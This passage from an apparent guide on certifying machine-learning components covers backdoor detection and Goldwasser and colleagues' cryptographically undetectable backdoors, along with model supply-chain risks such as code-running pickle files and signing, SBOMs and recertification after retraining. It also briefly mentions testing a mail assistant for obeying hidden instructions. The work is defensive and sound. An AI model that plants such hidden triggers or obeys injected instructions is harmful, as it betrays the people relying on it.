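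Other methods inspect what happens inside the network. The evaluators run all the training pictures labelled "speed limit 100" through it and record the values in one of the last layers. Genuine signs should produce similar values, while the marked stop signs form a separate group, because the network relies on different features to classify them as "100". This works even if nobody knows what the trigger looks like, but it requires the training data. It also raises false alarms, because electronic signs with glowing digits may form a separate group. A person can usually tell whether a group is harmless by looking at a few pictures from each one.

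Scanning the weights is the fastest approach. The evaluators train many small networks with and without backdoors, and train a program to tell the two apart from the weights alone. The program needs no pictures and no guess about the trigger, but it can recognise only traces like those in its training examples, so it may miss a backdoor that was planted in a different way or that is in a network of a different design.

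A detection rate from a research article applies to the networks and backdoors that the researchers tested, so a laboratory should measure its own detection rate. This is feasible for a small sign classifier. The laboratory can train 50 clean copies and 50 with backdoors of various kinds, without telling the staff who run the search which is which. Suppose the staff find 45 of the 50 backdoors and wrongly flag 3 clean copies. If 1% of delivered classifiers had a backdoor, then among 1,000 classifiers the staff would flag 9 of the 10 with backdoors and about 59 of the 990 clean ones. Only about one in eight flagged classifiers would have a backdoor. A classifier that passed would have about a 0.1% chance of containing one, compared with 1% before the search.

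The last figure holds only for backdoors similar to the 50 the laboratory planted. An attacker who knows the method will choose another kind, and in the worst case can choose one that no method will find.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it tell any customer how to change a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank approves the loan. The paper gives two ways to build such a backdoor and proves that it can be impossible to detect for anyone with realistic computing power.

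The first uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks whether the unimportant details of an input form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, the model changes its answer. A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the manipulated model differs from the original. Seeing some manipulated inputs does not help, because the tester cannot derive new ones from them. The method works for any model and assumes only that forging signatures is infeasible, but it does not hide the manipulation from a tester who can examine the model's internals.

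Such a tester cannot find the hidden function in the second construction, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The construction applies to simple networks in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but chooses random numbers with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change any input slightly and get a different answer. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which involves finding a hidden regularity in noisy data with many dimensions. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) for which nobody knows an efficient method. For a related type of network, the proof relies on the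 difficulty of another problem, finding a few meaningful variables in noisy data.

Both proofs assume that the underlying problems cannot be solved efficiently. This is a minor limitation, since modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions. A more serious one is that the second construction covers simple networks, whereas a modern sign classifier learns all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the construction extends to other common training methods. It would be unwise to rely on this limitation for protection, since Kaneko mentions later work that writes a hidden key directly into a model's weights.

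The result means that a certification laboratory cannot rule out a hidden function by searching, however long it searches, if somebody untrusted controlled the training. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, if a training method for robust models allows an undetectable backdoor, an attacker can make a model that looks robust but fails on any input after a particular change to it. A sound and efficient program that could prove the robust models robust would distinguish them from the attacker's model and so make the backdoor detectable. No such program can therefore exist for these training methods. Completed robustness proofs remain valid, but only for the small pixel changes they cover, which do not include a yellow mark.

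The result does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that an attacker who only poisons data will probably leave traces. Kaneko gives a proof for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the training algorithm can learn the attacker's rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many examples can learn it by running the same algorithm. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was simple and did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

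Kaneko's result is of limited use to a laboratory because the defender needs examples known to contain the trigger, and before an incident nobody has any. Access to the training data gives the laboratory the attacker's examples, but it still has to recognise them among the 40,000. The result is more useful after a marked stop sign has caused an accident, when investigators want to know which other marks would work. It does not cover attackers who compute special training pictures or control more than the data.

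### Evidence from the training process

How much a search is worth therefore depends on what the attacker could control. For the example classifier, there are three likely candidates:

| Who plants the backdoor | What he controls | Value of searching the model | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer at an outside company | Some pictures and their labels | Worthwhile, since labels alone cannot hide a cryptographic key | Records of where each picture came from, label checks sorted by supplier |
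| Engineer at the maker | Data, settings, random numbers and weights | May find nothing | A laboratory repeats the training |
| Employee at the supplier of the base model | Everything about the base model | May find nothing | Very little, so the car must limit the damage |

Controlling the training process starts with keeping records. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security community OWASP, recommends reproducible training pipelines, a chain of custody, and monitoring of the training data for statistical anomalies. This advice is meant for AI agents but suits the classifier equally well. In practice, the maker stores each delivery of photographs unchanged, records who added, relabelled or deleted a picture, and requires a second person to approve each change. If a former contractor relabels 80 stop signs, the log should show it, and the evaluators can test this by making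 such a change themselves.

Reproducible training is the strongest evidence against tampering by an engineer. The maker hands over the frozen data, code and settings, and the laboratory repeats the training. If the resulting weights exactly match those in the car, nobody changed them afterwards. Makers have to prepare for this, because graphics cards may add numbers in a varying order, and the rounding differences grow during training until the results no longer match.

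Matching weights don't rule out the backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues, because repeating the training with the engineer's random numbers reproduces it. The laboratory should therefore choose the random numbers itself, after the maker has frozen everything else. Alternatively, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the maker prove it drew the numbers properly, or that several parties generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one of them is honest. They also discuss cryptographic proofs that the training was done correctly. With such proofs the laboratory doesn't have to repeat the training, but producing them takes the maker far more computing than the training itself.

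Repeating the training on poisoned photographs also reproduces their effect on the model, so it complements the data checks but cannot replace them. It also covers only the training that the maker did. A laboratory can repeat the fine-tuning of a small classifier in hours, but the supplier of the base model will rarely hand over its training data. Further training by the maker does not reliably remove a backdoor in the base model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

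They also examined adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, to mask the trigger. This works only if the defender knows how large the trigger can be. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger, and adding enough noise to stop this may make the classifier useless on ordinary signs.

The remaining measure is to limit the harm that a wrong output can do. The maker cannot prove that the classifier will never read a stop sign as "speed limit 100", but the car manufacturer can build the speed assistant so that this reading has little effect. The assistant could accept a lower limit at once and a higher one only if the map also shows it. The yellow mark would then make the car speed up only where the map also allowed 100. An attacker could still cause a false low limit, so the assistant must also brake gently and leave hard braking to other systems. The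 drawback is that the car will sometimes drive too slowly after roadworks, until the map is updated.

Such a rule is ordinary software. Evaluators can read it, test it with every possible class and confirm in an afternoon that it never raises the speed based on the classifier's output alone. This result holds whether the misreading comes from a backdoor, a sticker computed to fool the classifier, or dirt, and it still holds after the classifier is retrained. But the rule is part of the car, so a certificate for the classifier can only state it as a condition of use, and each car manufacturer has to show that it meets the condition.

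## Checking the supply chain of a model

A speed rule in the car limits the harm from a bad base model, but the maker of the sign classifier still needs to know what it has bought and whether the delivery is genuine. Several outside organisations contributed to the finished component, and an attacker could exploit each contribution in a different way.

| Part | Source in the example | How someone could tamper with it |
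|---|---|---|
| Base model | Outside supplier, through a download platform | Hide a backdoor in the weights, add program code to the file, or swap the file on the platform |
| Photographs | The maker's test drives and outside companies | Deliver marked signs with wrong labels |
| Software libraries | Public package indexes | Publish a manipulated version, or a package with a confusingly similar name |
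| Training service | Rented computers in a data centre | Use a stolen login to change data or weights during training |
| Conversion tool and chip | Chip manufacturer | Alter the weights while rounding them for the chip, or install manipulated firmware |

Stolen logins and manipulated firmware also threaten ordinary software, and the usual security measures help against them. Model files need special attention because most people treat them as data, although some can run code.

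### Model files that run code

Many developers who use PyTorch, a popular framework for training neural networks, save their models with pickle, the Python programming language's own format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. Some of them name a function and its arguments, and Python calls that function while loading the file. Normal model files use this to create tables of numbers, but an attacker can name a function that starts any program on the computer. The program runs before the model is used, even if the weights in the file are genuine.

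In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face. Loading either one opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. The platform's scanner had not flagged the files because the attackers had compressed them in an unusual way. The malicious instructions were at the start of each file, so they ran before loading failed on the damaged data that followed.

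The maker of the sign classifier can avoid this by accepting only formats that cannot contain instructions. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, stores a short description of the tables followed by the bare numbers. If the supplier offers only a pickle file, the maker can convert it on an isolated computer that holds no photographs, passwords or signing keys. Some models also come with their own Python code, which somebody has to read separately. None of this protects against a backdoor in the weights, because a safe format stores manipulated weights unchanged.

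Reviewing a library's published source code can miss malicious code in the packages that users install. In December 2024, attackers interfered with the automatic process that builds the packages for Ultralytics, a library many developers use to detect objects in pictures. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 then contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers, although the source code on the project's public page was clean.

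### The G7 list of minimum elements

After an attack like the one on Ultralytics, a company first has to find out whether it uses the affected version. For ordinary software, it can check the software bill of materials (SBOM). According to *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a report by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in 2023 that SBOMs should also cover AI models and their dependencies, including data.

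The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies took up the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025), which the BSI published on 12 June 2025. The paper set out the concept but only outlined the types of information. Experts led by the BSI and Italy's ACN worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the result on 12 May 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission.

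The guidance contains 50 elements in seven groups, which the working group calls clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the SBOM, when, with which tool and at what stage of development; the author's digital signature; which component includes or derives from which |
| System level properties | 9 | Name, producer and version of the AI system; its components; how data flow between them and to outside services; inputs, outputs and intended use |
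| Models | 13 | Name, version and producer of each model; a hash of the file; the earlier model from which it derives; training methods, known limitations and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Content, origin, collection and labelling of each data set; its hash; statistical properties; whether it contains personal or otherwise sensitive data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a list of hardware parts, if one exists |
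| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures; certificates and standards; security contact; a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements such as robustness; operating figures such as response time |

A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can realistically construct a second file with the same hash. If the SBOM's author has no access to the model file, the guidance recommends entering "unknown" for the hash. This is more useful than a blank because it shows the buyer that the author didn't just forget the hash.

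The list is voluntary and supplements the elements of an ordinary SBOM, which the BSI, CISA and other agencies revised in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Cyber Resilience Act will require an ordinary SBOM for many products, but it excludes car components such as the sign classifier, so a car manufacturer that wants one should ask for it in the contract. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the AI list could also help companies meet at least some obligations under the AI Act.

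According to the German trade article *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* in IT-Administrator, buyers of AI systems should be able to insist on an SBOM that covers at least these elements. The article includes possible biases in the training data among them, but the guidance has no separate element for bias, only one for statistical properties such as mean and variance. A buyer who cares about bias therefore has to ask for that information separately.

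The working group considered an element describing how far a system makes decisions on its own, which would help to judge the damage from a compromise. It left the element out, partly because countries may regulate the subject differently. The omission matters little for a sign classifier but a good deal for the mail assistant from the earlier example, because the buyer has to work out from the data-flow element whether the assistant can only read messages or also send them.

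### An SBOM for the example classifier

The table below contains invented entries and is much shorter than a real SBOM, which would be a file in a machine-readable format such as CycloneDX or SPDX. It shows only the beginning and end of each hash because SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters.

| Cluster | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Written by the classifier's maker after training, 2 March 2026; SBOM version 1.0; signed by the maker |
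| System | Sign classifier 4.0; consists of pre-processing, model and post-processing; takes marked regions of camera pictures and outputs one of 43 sign classes; uses no outside services; intended for speed assistants |
| Model 1 | Base model 2.1 from the outside supplier; SHA-256 7c1e…a94f; developed for general image recognition |
| Model 2 | Classifier weights 4.0; SHA-256 03bd…5e72; derived from base model 2.1 by fine-tuning with PyTorch 2.5.1 |
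| Data set 1 | 40,000 photographs of German signs; SHA-256 e8f0…21c6; from the maker's test drives and three outside companies; number plates blurred |
| Data set 2 | Training data of the base model; "photographs from the internet" according to the supplier; hash unknown |
| Infrastructure | Runtime software for neural networks, version 1.20; link to the control unit's hardware list |
| Security | Component checks a signature on the weights; training included pictures with stickers; no certificate for the model; link to the maker's security notices |
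| Performance | No successful sticker in 150 test approaches; 12 milliseconds per picture |

When the delivery arrives, the car manufacturer's staff can calculate the SHA-256 value of the weights file and compare it with the value in the SBOM, 03bd…5e72. If the values match, the file is the one listed. They also have to check the maker's signature on the SBOM, since an attacker who can replace the weights on a download page can probably replace an unsigned SBOM there too. If the classifier has a certificate, the manufacturer should also compare the hash with the one in the certification report.

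The second check is a search for known vulnerabilities. A scanner that compares the list with a public database will report CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw in PyTorch up to version 2.5.1. PyTorch has a loading mode meant to accept only weights and ignore other instructions in a pickle file, but the flaw meant that a malicious file could run code even in this mode. Version 2.6.0 fixed it.

Someone still has to interpret the match. PyTorch is not in the car, so an attacker cannot use the flaw against a driver. But the maker may have used version 2.5.1 to load the supplier's file on the computers that also hold its photographs. The manufacturer should ask what format the file had, whether the maker opened it on an isolated computer, and whether the maker has updated PyTorch since. A purchasing department that only counts matches would either reject a harmless product or dismiss a real risk to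 the training process.

An SBOM can also help months after the purchase. Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in base model 2.1. A manufacturer with 200 AI components from different suppliers can search their SBOMs for the model's hash, 7c1e…a94f, and find every product that derives from it. The search works only if suppliers list the base model separately, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. A supplier who lists only the finished model still meets much of the guidance.

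The entries for data set 1 help a laboratory repeat the fine-tuning, since it can use the hash to check that it has received the same 40,000 photographs. The hash would still match if 80 of them carried the yellow mark from the backdoor example, because the marked pictures would already have been in the collection when the maker calculated the hash.

Vulnerability databases are much less helpful for the weights than for the libraries, because they rarely list weaknesses of individual models. Under the guidance, the maker therefore links to its own vulnerability information, whose usefulness depends on the maker's willingness to disclose weaknesses. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself stresses that an SBOM is not sufficient and has to feed into scanners, security notices and similar tools.

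### Signed models

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, published a specification for signing models. It addresses the difficulty of signing large models, which can consist of dozens of files and total hundreds of gigabytes.

The signing program calculates a hash for each file and writes all the hashes into a list. It then signs the list with a secret key and saves the result in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. The recipient's program calculates the hashes again, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered, added or removed a file that the list should cover.

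Suppliers can sign a model with their own key, a certificate from their company, or Sigstore. Sigstore is a free service that issues a certificate valid for a few minutes once the signer has logged in, and records the signature in a public log. Suppliers can watch this log for signatures their staff never made, which helps them detect when an identity has been stolen.

Recipients have to know whose signature to expect. An attacker can register a name that differs from the supplier's by one letter and sign a manipulated model under it. The verification program will report a valid signature, and recipients will detect the difference only if a person or an automated rule compares the name with the purchase contract.

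A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account released exactly these files. For the sign classifier, this protects against someone swapping the base model on the download platform. It does not help if an employee of the supplier planted a backdoor before the signing, because the supplier then unknowingly signs the manipulated weights. A certifier can therefore accept the signature as evidence of origin, but should not count it as evidence that the model is harmless.

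### Signed build records

A build record adds information about how a file was made. In-toto, an open format for such records, and SLSA, a framework of security levels built around them, were developed for ordinary software but can also be used for model training. For the classifier, the record could list the training service that produced the weights (hash 03bd…5e72), the production date (1 March 2026), the base model (7c1e…a94f), the data set (e8f0…21c6) and the version of the training code.

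An engineer who signs the record of his own training run can falsify it. Level 1 of the SLSA framework requires only that a record exist. At level 2, a hosted service generates and signs the record, and at level 3 the service also keeps the signing key away from the people and programs that run on the service. Level 3 is appropriate where insiders are a concern, as they are for the classifier.

The Ultralytics attack shows both the use and the limits of such records. The attackers published two manipulated versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, with an old access key, bypassing the project's official build process. These packages had no record from that process, so a user who required one would have rejected them. But two earlier manipulated versions came out of the official process, which the attackers had infiltrated. A truthful record for those versions names the right project and process, so it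 would have reassured the same user.

Build records could also help suppliers who want to keep their training data secret. The supplier of the base model can record a hash of its data set without showing anyone the images. If someone discovers a backdoor later, the supplier can give investigators the data, and they can check that the hash matches. This requires the supplier to keep the data for years, and until it hands them over, nobody outside can tell whether the data are clean.

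The next table sets out how much a buyer can conclude from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one on the list | Who wrote the list |
| Valid signature on the model | The holder of the key or account released these files | Whether the model contains a backdoor; whether somebody stole the key |
| Signed build record | The signing service reports these inputs and this process | Whether the inputs were clean; whether an attacker controlled the process |
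| SBOM for AI | Its author claims that the product consists of these parts | Whether the list is complete and correct |

### The BSI's catalogue for external generative models

Federal authorities that use a generative model usually get it from an outside company and see neither the training data nor, in many cases, the weights. The BSI wrote a criteria catalogue for them in 2025. According to usd, it is a non-binding guide, available only in German, that takes a risk-based approach and covers a system from development through operation to decommissioning. It includes guidance on risk analysis, documentation and regular reviews.

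The authority with the mail assistant could apply this step by step. Before buying, it would analyse what could go wrong if the model followed a hidden instruction or if the supplier stored citizens' letters. During operation, it would record which model version it uses and which rights the assistant has, and review both at fixed intervals. When it stops using the assistant, it would withdraw the assistant's access to the mailbox and have the supplier delete stored data, which is easy to forget when a newer product is already running.

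This suits a customer with little influence over the model, because the authority can do most of it alone. Like the finance catalogue, it has no thresholds. A consultant at usd recommends it as a template for internal guidelines but warns that applying it takes considerable expertise, which may have to come from outside. A small authority may not have anybody who can judge a supplier's answer about its training data.

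### When the supplier discloses little

An evaluator faces the same problem when a component contains a model whose supplier will not explain it. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a white paper from Fraunhofer IAIS, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) propose separating the question of whether the supplied model is correct and trustworthy from the question of whether the application built on it does its job. They think suppliers of large models have so much market power that nobody will get an answer to the first question without pressure from regulators or customers. They consider the second more urgent because developers can build such applications so quickly that many will skip quality assurance.

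They compare the situation with program code written by an AI model. A development team would test such code against its specification, as it would test a colleague's, and trust it if it passed. Similarly, a laboratory can test whether the sign classifier reads signs correctly without knowing how the supplier trained the base model.

The comparison holds for ordinary errors, which occur in tests at roughly the same rate as on the road. It is weaker for deliberate manipulation. A programmer may spot a hidden command in the generated code, but inspection and testing can both miss a backdoor in the weights. Good test results therefore cannot make up for missing information about the base model if the security target lists the supplier or its staff as possible attackers.

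Some applications are also harder to test than others. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to systematically describe all the inputs a foundation model might receive. The sign classifier has a narrow task, so its maker can list light conditions, distances and sign types. For the mail assistant, the laboratory can only test samples from an unlimited range of letters, so it can claim less about how the assistant will behave.

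How much a certifier can assess depends on what the supplier hands over. Suppliers often call a model "open", but a G7 typology distinguishes several degrees of openness. For the most open models, the supplier releases the weights, the code for using and training the model, and the full training data, free of charge and under an open-source licence. Many "open" models come with only the weights.

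| Supplier provides | What a certifier can assess | What the claim must exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training code and data | Hash, licence and file format; attacks using the weights; checks of the data; repeated training, if affordable | Manipulated data that nobody recognised |
| Weights only | Hash, licence and file format; attacks using the weights; search for triggers | Origin and quality of the training data; functions that the supplier or its staff hid |
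| Access through an interface only | Behaviour of the finished application; access rights; contract and supplier's audit reports | Everything inside the model; any model version other than the one tested |

The base model in the example belongs in the middle row. A fair claim could state that the finished classifier withstands a named kind of sticker, that its weights derive from a file with a given hash, and that a named search method found no triggers. It would add that the evaluation did not cover the supplier's training data or functions hidden in the base model. The car manufacturer can then decide whether it needs the map-based speed rule. Without that exclusion, it might reasonably assume that the laboratory had ruled out a backdoor.

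An exclusion also has to leave something worth certifying. If the mail assistant's model is accessible only through an interface, a certificate that excludes the model and covers only the login page and encryption would be correct but almost useless to a buyer worried about prompt injection. Evaluators can make the certificate more useful by testing what the application allows the model to do, because those limits hold regardless of what the supplier keeps secret.

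### How many firms check their suppliers

Mock and colleagues consider pressure from customers one way to get answers, but this only works if customers ask. In a survey published by the TÜV-Verband and the BSI in October 2026, 42% of firms said they check their AI suppliers or providers. According to dpa's *Firmen zumeist nicht speziell für KI-Angriffe gewappnet*, the polling institute forsa questioned managers or staff responsible for IT or AI at 505 companies with at least 20 employees in July.

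The press release does not state whether the 42% refers to all companies, those that use AI, or those that use it or plan to. It can hardly be all companies. In the same list, 29% have taken no measures to secure their own use of AI, so 71% have taken at least one, but only 49% of companies use AI and another 9% plan to within a year. If the base is companies that use AI or plan to, about 120 of some 290 check their suppliers, which is roughly a quarter of all companies surveyed. If the base is only current users, the share of all companies is about a fifth. The survey also found that 42% of companies neither use AI nor plan to, which is a separate figure.

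A "check" could mean anything from reading a supplier's website to comparing file hashes. More firms look at the product itself, and 52% of those that use AI test applications for security and other criteria before using them. Focusing on the product makes sense for a buyer who cannot get information from a large supplier, but testing the application will not reveal a manipulated library on the supplier's side. Checks on suppliers were already uncommon outside AI. According to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV Cybersecurity Studie 2025* (2025), one company in three set security requirements for its suppliers.

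Buyers seem more interested in certificates. Of the firms that use AI or plan to, 51% call certification by an independent testing organisation an important selection criterion, and 69% expect independent tests to make applications safer and more reliable. The TÜV companies sell such tests, but the answers are plausible because a certificate saves each buyer from investigating every supplier. An SBOM is only the maker's own statement. A laboratory could make it much more useful by picking a few entries at random, tracing each back to the original file and delivery records, and reporting how many were wrong.

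## Keeping an assessment valid when the model changes

The hash in the SBOM identifies one file of weights, and the laboratory's results apply only to that file. A year later, the maker of the sign classifier adds 4,000 photographs to its training set of 40,000, retrains the model and releases version 5.0. The car manufacturer then has to decide how much of the evidence for version 4.0 it can still use.

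### How an assessment goes out of date

Retraining can change which signs the classifier misreads even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose version 4.0 misreads 80 of 10,000 test photographs and version 5.0 misreads 75. If the two versions share only 30 of these errors, version 5.0 makes 45 errors that version 4.0 did not. A sticker that did not cause a misreading before may now cause one. A car manufacturer that fine-tunes the classifier on pictures from its own camera causes the same problem, even if it keeps the version number.

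Compressing the model for the car's chip also changes it. The chip may store each weight as one of 256 values, which shifts every score slightly. If a picture scored 5.21 for "60" and 5.18 for "80", rounding the weights can reverse the order. Clear pictures rarely change class, but attackers look for borderline ones.

The supplier of a rented model may change it without the customer's knowledge. If an authority tests its mail assistant in March and the supplier replaces the model behind the same name in April, the March results describe a model that is no longer running. The contract can require a fixed version and notice of changes. To detect a change, the authority can also send the assistant the same test e-mails every night and count how often it obeys a hidden instruction. Comparing the wording of the answers would not work, because it varies even when the model stays the same.

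An assessment can also become outdated even if the model stays the same. In the earlier scoring example, a published tool cut the attack's score from 11 points to 5. The inputs can drift too, for instance when a road authority introduces a new sign design or a new car model has a different camera. If the classifier rejected 0.5% of signs as unreadable last year and 1.5% this year, the inputs have probably changed, but someone has to look at the pictures to find out how.

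### A new evaluation for each version

Under the Cybersecurity Act, the legal basis of EUCC, each certification scheme sets its own rules for updates. According to recital 96 of the Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 96*), schemes should specify when an update requires recertification or a narrower certificate.

Under EUCC, the maker sends the certification body an analysis of the change and its effects on security. If the body considers the change minor, it can extend the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. After a major change, the laboratory re-evaluates the product but can reuse results that the change does not affect. The BSI's older national procedure had similar options, listed in BSI (2018) as maintenance, reassessment and a partial re-evaluation of the development environment. Reassessment means testing an unchanged product against current attacks, which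 a model needs as much as any other product.

The maker's analysis for version 5.0 would show that only the weights file had changed. The weights determine every answer the classifier gives, so the certification body should treat retraining as a major change, even though a single changed file would be a good argument for a minor change in most products.

Frequent recertification is possible where the methods are established. In a series of certificates for connector software used in the German health network, the BSI signed the report for certificate 1209-V2 on 10 June 2025 (BSI, 2025), and sec-certs dates the next certificate to 24 February 2026, about eight and a half months later. But the connector has a protection profile, and its evaluators can examine changes in the code.

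Slow recertification can discourage updates. According to idw's *AKOS* (2026), an announcement by Germany's cybersecurity research funder, the Cyberagentur, operators and makers of critical systems sometimes avoid or delay updates to escape recertification, so known vulnerabilities stay open longer. The agency's new AKOS programme will study how to predict an update's effects on the whole system, speed up testing and certify continuously. The agency is still looking for research partners, so the results will come too late for the classifier's next few versions.

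The firewall maker genua has already tried certifying an update mechanism together with the product. In 2021 the BSI certified its firewall genugate 10.0 and, according to Bundesdruckerei's *Unique Worldwide* (2021), accepted for the first time a patch-management component that genua had developed. Industry of Things' *Bundesamt zertifiziert Patch-Management* reports that the laboratory examined how genua creates and signs patches, and that the firewall's software checks each patch before installing it. EUCC now has patch rules that let a maker with an approved procedure ship the fix for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product. For the classifier, such a procedure would show that only the maker's weights reach the car, but not how well the classifier reads signs with them.

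### Changes planned in advance under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

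A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could document a plan to retrain the model every quarter on new applications, with the same inputs, the same tests and a minimum result for each test. Retraining within these limits would probably not be a substantial modification. Adding an analysis of video interviews would require a new assessment. The exemption is worded for systems that learn during operation, so a provider that retrains in its own offices should take legal advice on whether the general definition protects it equally.

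The company in this example writes the plan, checks its own system and decides whether a change stayed within the plan. A vague plan, such as "regular retraining to maintain quality", would allow almost any change. Plans should therefore name the data sources, tests and limits precisely enough that a market surveillance authority could later identify a retraining that violated them.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule. According to Mondaq's *Der EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) und Software*, anyone further down the supply chain who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. An installer who retrains a security camera's person detector on warehouse footage and sells the result could therefore count as its manufacturer under the Act.

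### Certifying the development process

The BSI's guideline TR-03185, *Secure Software Lifecycle*, sets requirements for how a manufacturer develops software. According to a trade news item from Fiscal Solutions, *BSI Enables Faster Software Updates Without Recertification*, a certificate under the guideline is valid for three years, with yearly surveillance audits. During that time, the manufacturer needs no recertification, maintenance procedure or change notice to update a certified product. The BSI started this as a voluntary pilot in February 2026 for health apps that it certifies under another guideline, TR-03161, and plans to extend it to other guidelines.

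The BSI's English page on the guideline describes its purpose but not these certification terms. A maker should therefore have the BSI confirm these terms in writing, especially the absence of change notices, before planning releases around them.

In August 2026, Mittelstand Cafe's *DUX Healthcare erhält als erstes Unternehmen in Deutschland die Zertifizierung* (2026) reported that DUX was the first company in Germany to be certified, with secuvera as the testing laboratory. DUX runs a platform with more than 80 prepared modules on which other companies build health apps (secuvera, 2026), so a well-run process could benefit many apps and a mistake in it could harm them. Health apps are a demanding field for a pilot because patients entrust them with their symptoms, as Biselli (2026) notes in *Wie die Sicherheit von digitalen Gesundheitsanwendungen geprüft wird*.

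There is no evidence yet that anyone has applied the guideline to a machine learning component. The passage on AI in version 1.1.1, dated 2 July 2026, concerns tools for programmers, such as code assistants and vulnerability scanners. Mittelstand Cafe's *Sichere Softwareentwicklung mit Code-Assistenten*, a press release from a company that sells checks for such assistants, states that the BSI still certifies against the German text of August 2024, and only against the part for proprietary software. The sign classifier could not use the route anyway, because the BSI has no guideline for certifying such a product.

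A health app that contains a model could use it, but it is unclear how the process requirements apply to weights. The guideline requires a check of the source code for bugs, third-party components from trustworthy sources, and a documented release after successful tests. Checking the source code would reveal nothing about retrained weights. The rule on third-party components could sensibly apply to a pretrained base model, although it was probably written for program libraries. The release rule fits best, but a maker could meet it by successfully testing only accuracy on clean inputs.

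### Does a process certificate weaken the claim about the product?

Supporters of process certification can point to the delays that AKOS is meant to solve, and argue that a certified version with a known vulnerability is worse for patients than a repaired version that no laboratory has assessed. I find this convincing for ordinary software, because a second developer can review a fix to the login page and existing tests show whether the rest still works.

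The objection is that buyers will assume the product's certificate covers the version they install, although the laboratory tested an earlier one. Yearly audits help only a little. If a maker releases twelve versions a year and skips the security tests for two of them, an auditor who examines three versions at random has a 55% chance of missing both.

The objection is stronger for models, because no colleague can review retrained weights in this way. I would accept a process certificate for retrained weights only if it specified the attacks and pass marks for every release and the auditor repeated the attacks on versions they chose. Such a certificate would combine process and product testing. It would also need a public list of versions showing which ones an outsider has tested.

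Process evidence is becoming more common. The Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers show conformity through a comprehensive quality system, called Module H. The BSI guideline TR-03183 describes how they can build on an existing information security management system, according to IT-Administrator's *BSI schafft Klarheit beim Cyber Resilience Act*. Following the guideline is voluntary and does not create a presumption of conformity.

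### Repeated audits and continuous checks

A cloud provider can repeat its type 2 audit every year, so that each report covers the period after the last. Customers then learn whether staff followed the release rules throughout, but only months later. Between audits, the provider could use automated checks.

To keep assessments valid, researchers at the Fraunhofer institute AISEC have built CONFIRMATE, a framework aimed at the Cyber Resilience Act. According to IT-Administrator's *Compliance im Dauerbetrieb*, programs collect evidence from cloud settings, source code and documents. Each item gets an identifier, a time stamp, the component it concerns and the tool that produced it. The framework compares the items with machine-readable metrics and combines the results into a verdict for each legal requirement. Auditors can trace every verdict back to the raw data.

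The maker of the sign classifier could add a program that runs after every training session and stores the hash of the weights, the accuracy and the result of a fixed attack. The system would raise an alarm if the attack's success rate exceeded the limit, and the car manufacturer could see the alarm the same day. It would not detect an attack with a new kind of sticker until someone wrote a test for it. The AISEC researchers are still studying how best to translate legal requirements into metrics, and their pilots showed that the language model that reads the documents needs human oversight. I would use such a system to decide when to call the laboratory, and leave the certification decision to people.

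### The classifier's yearly retraining

The maker and the laboratory can agree before the first certification which evidence they will renew each year. A possible plan for version 5.0 looks like this:

| Evidence for version 4.0 | Work for version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Signature check and interface limits | Compare the program's hash; if it matches, test only that the component accepts 5.0 and then refuses 4.0 |
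| Accuracy in daylight, rain and darkness | Repeat in full |
| Evasion attack using the weights | Repeat on the compressed weights of 5.0 |
| Stickers on the test track | Film the old stickers again and design new ones against 5.0 |
| Search for backdoor triggers | Repeat in full |
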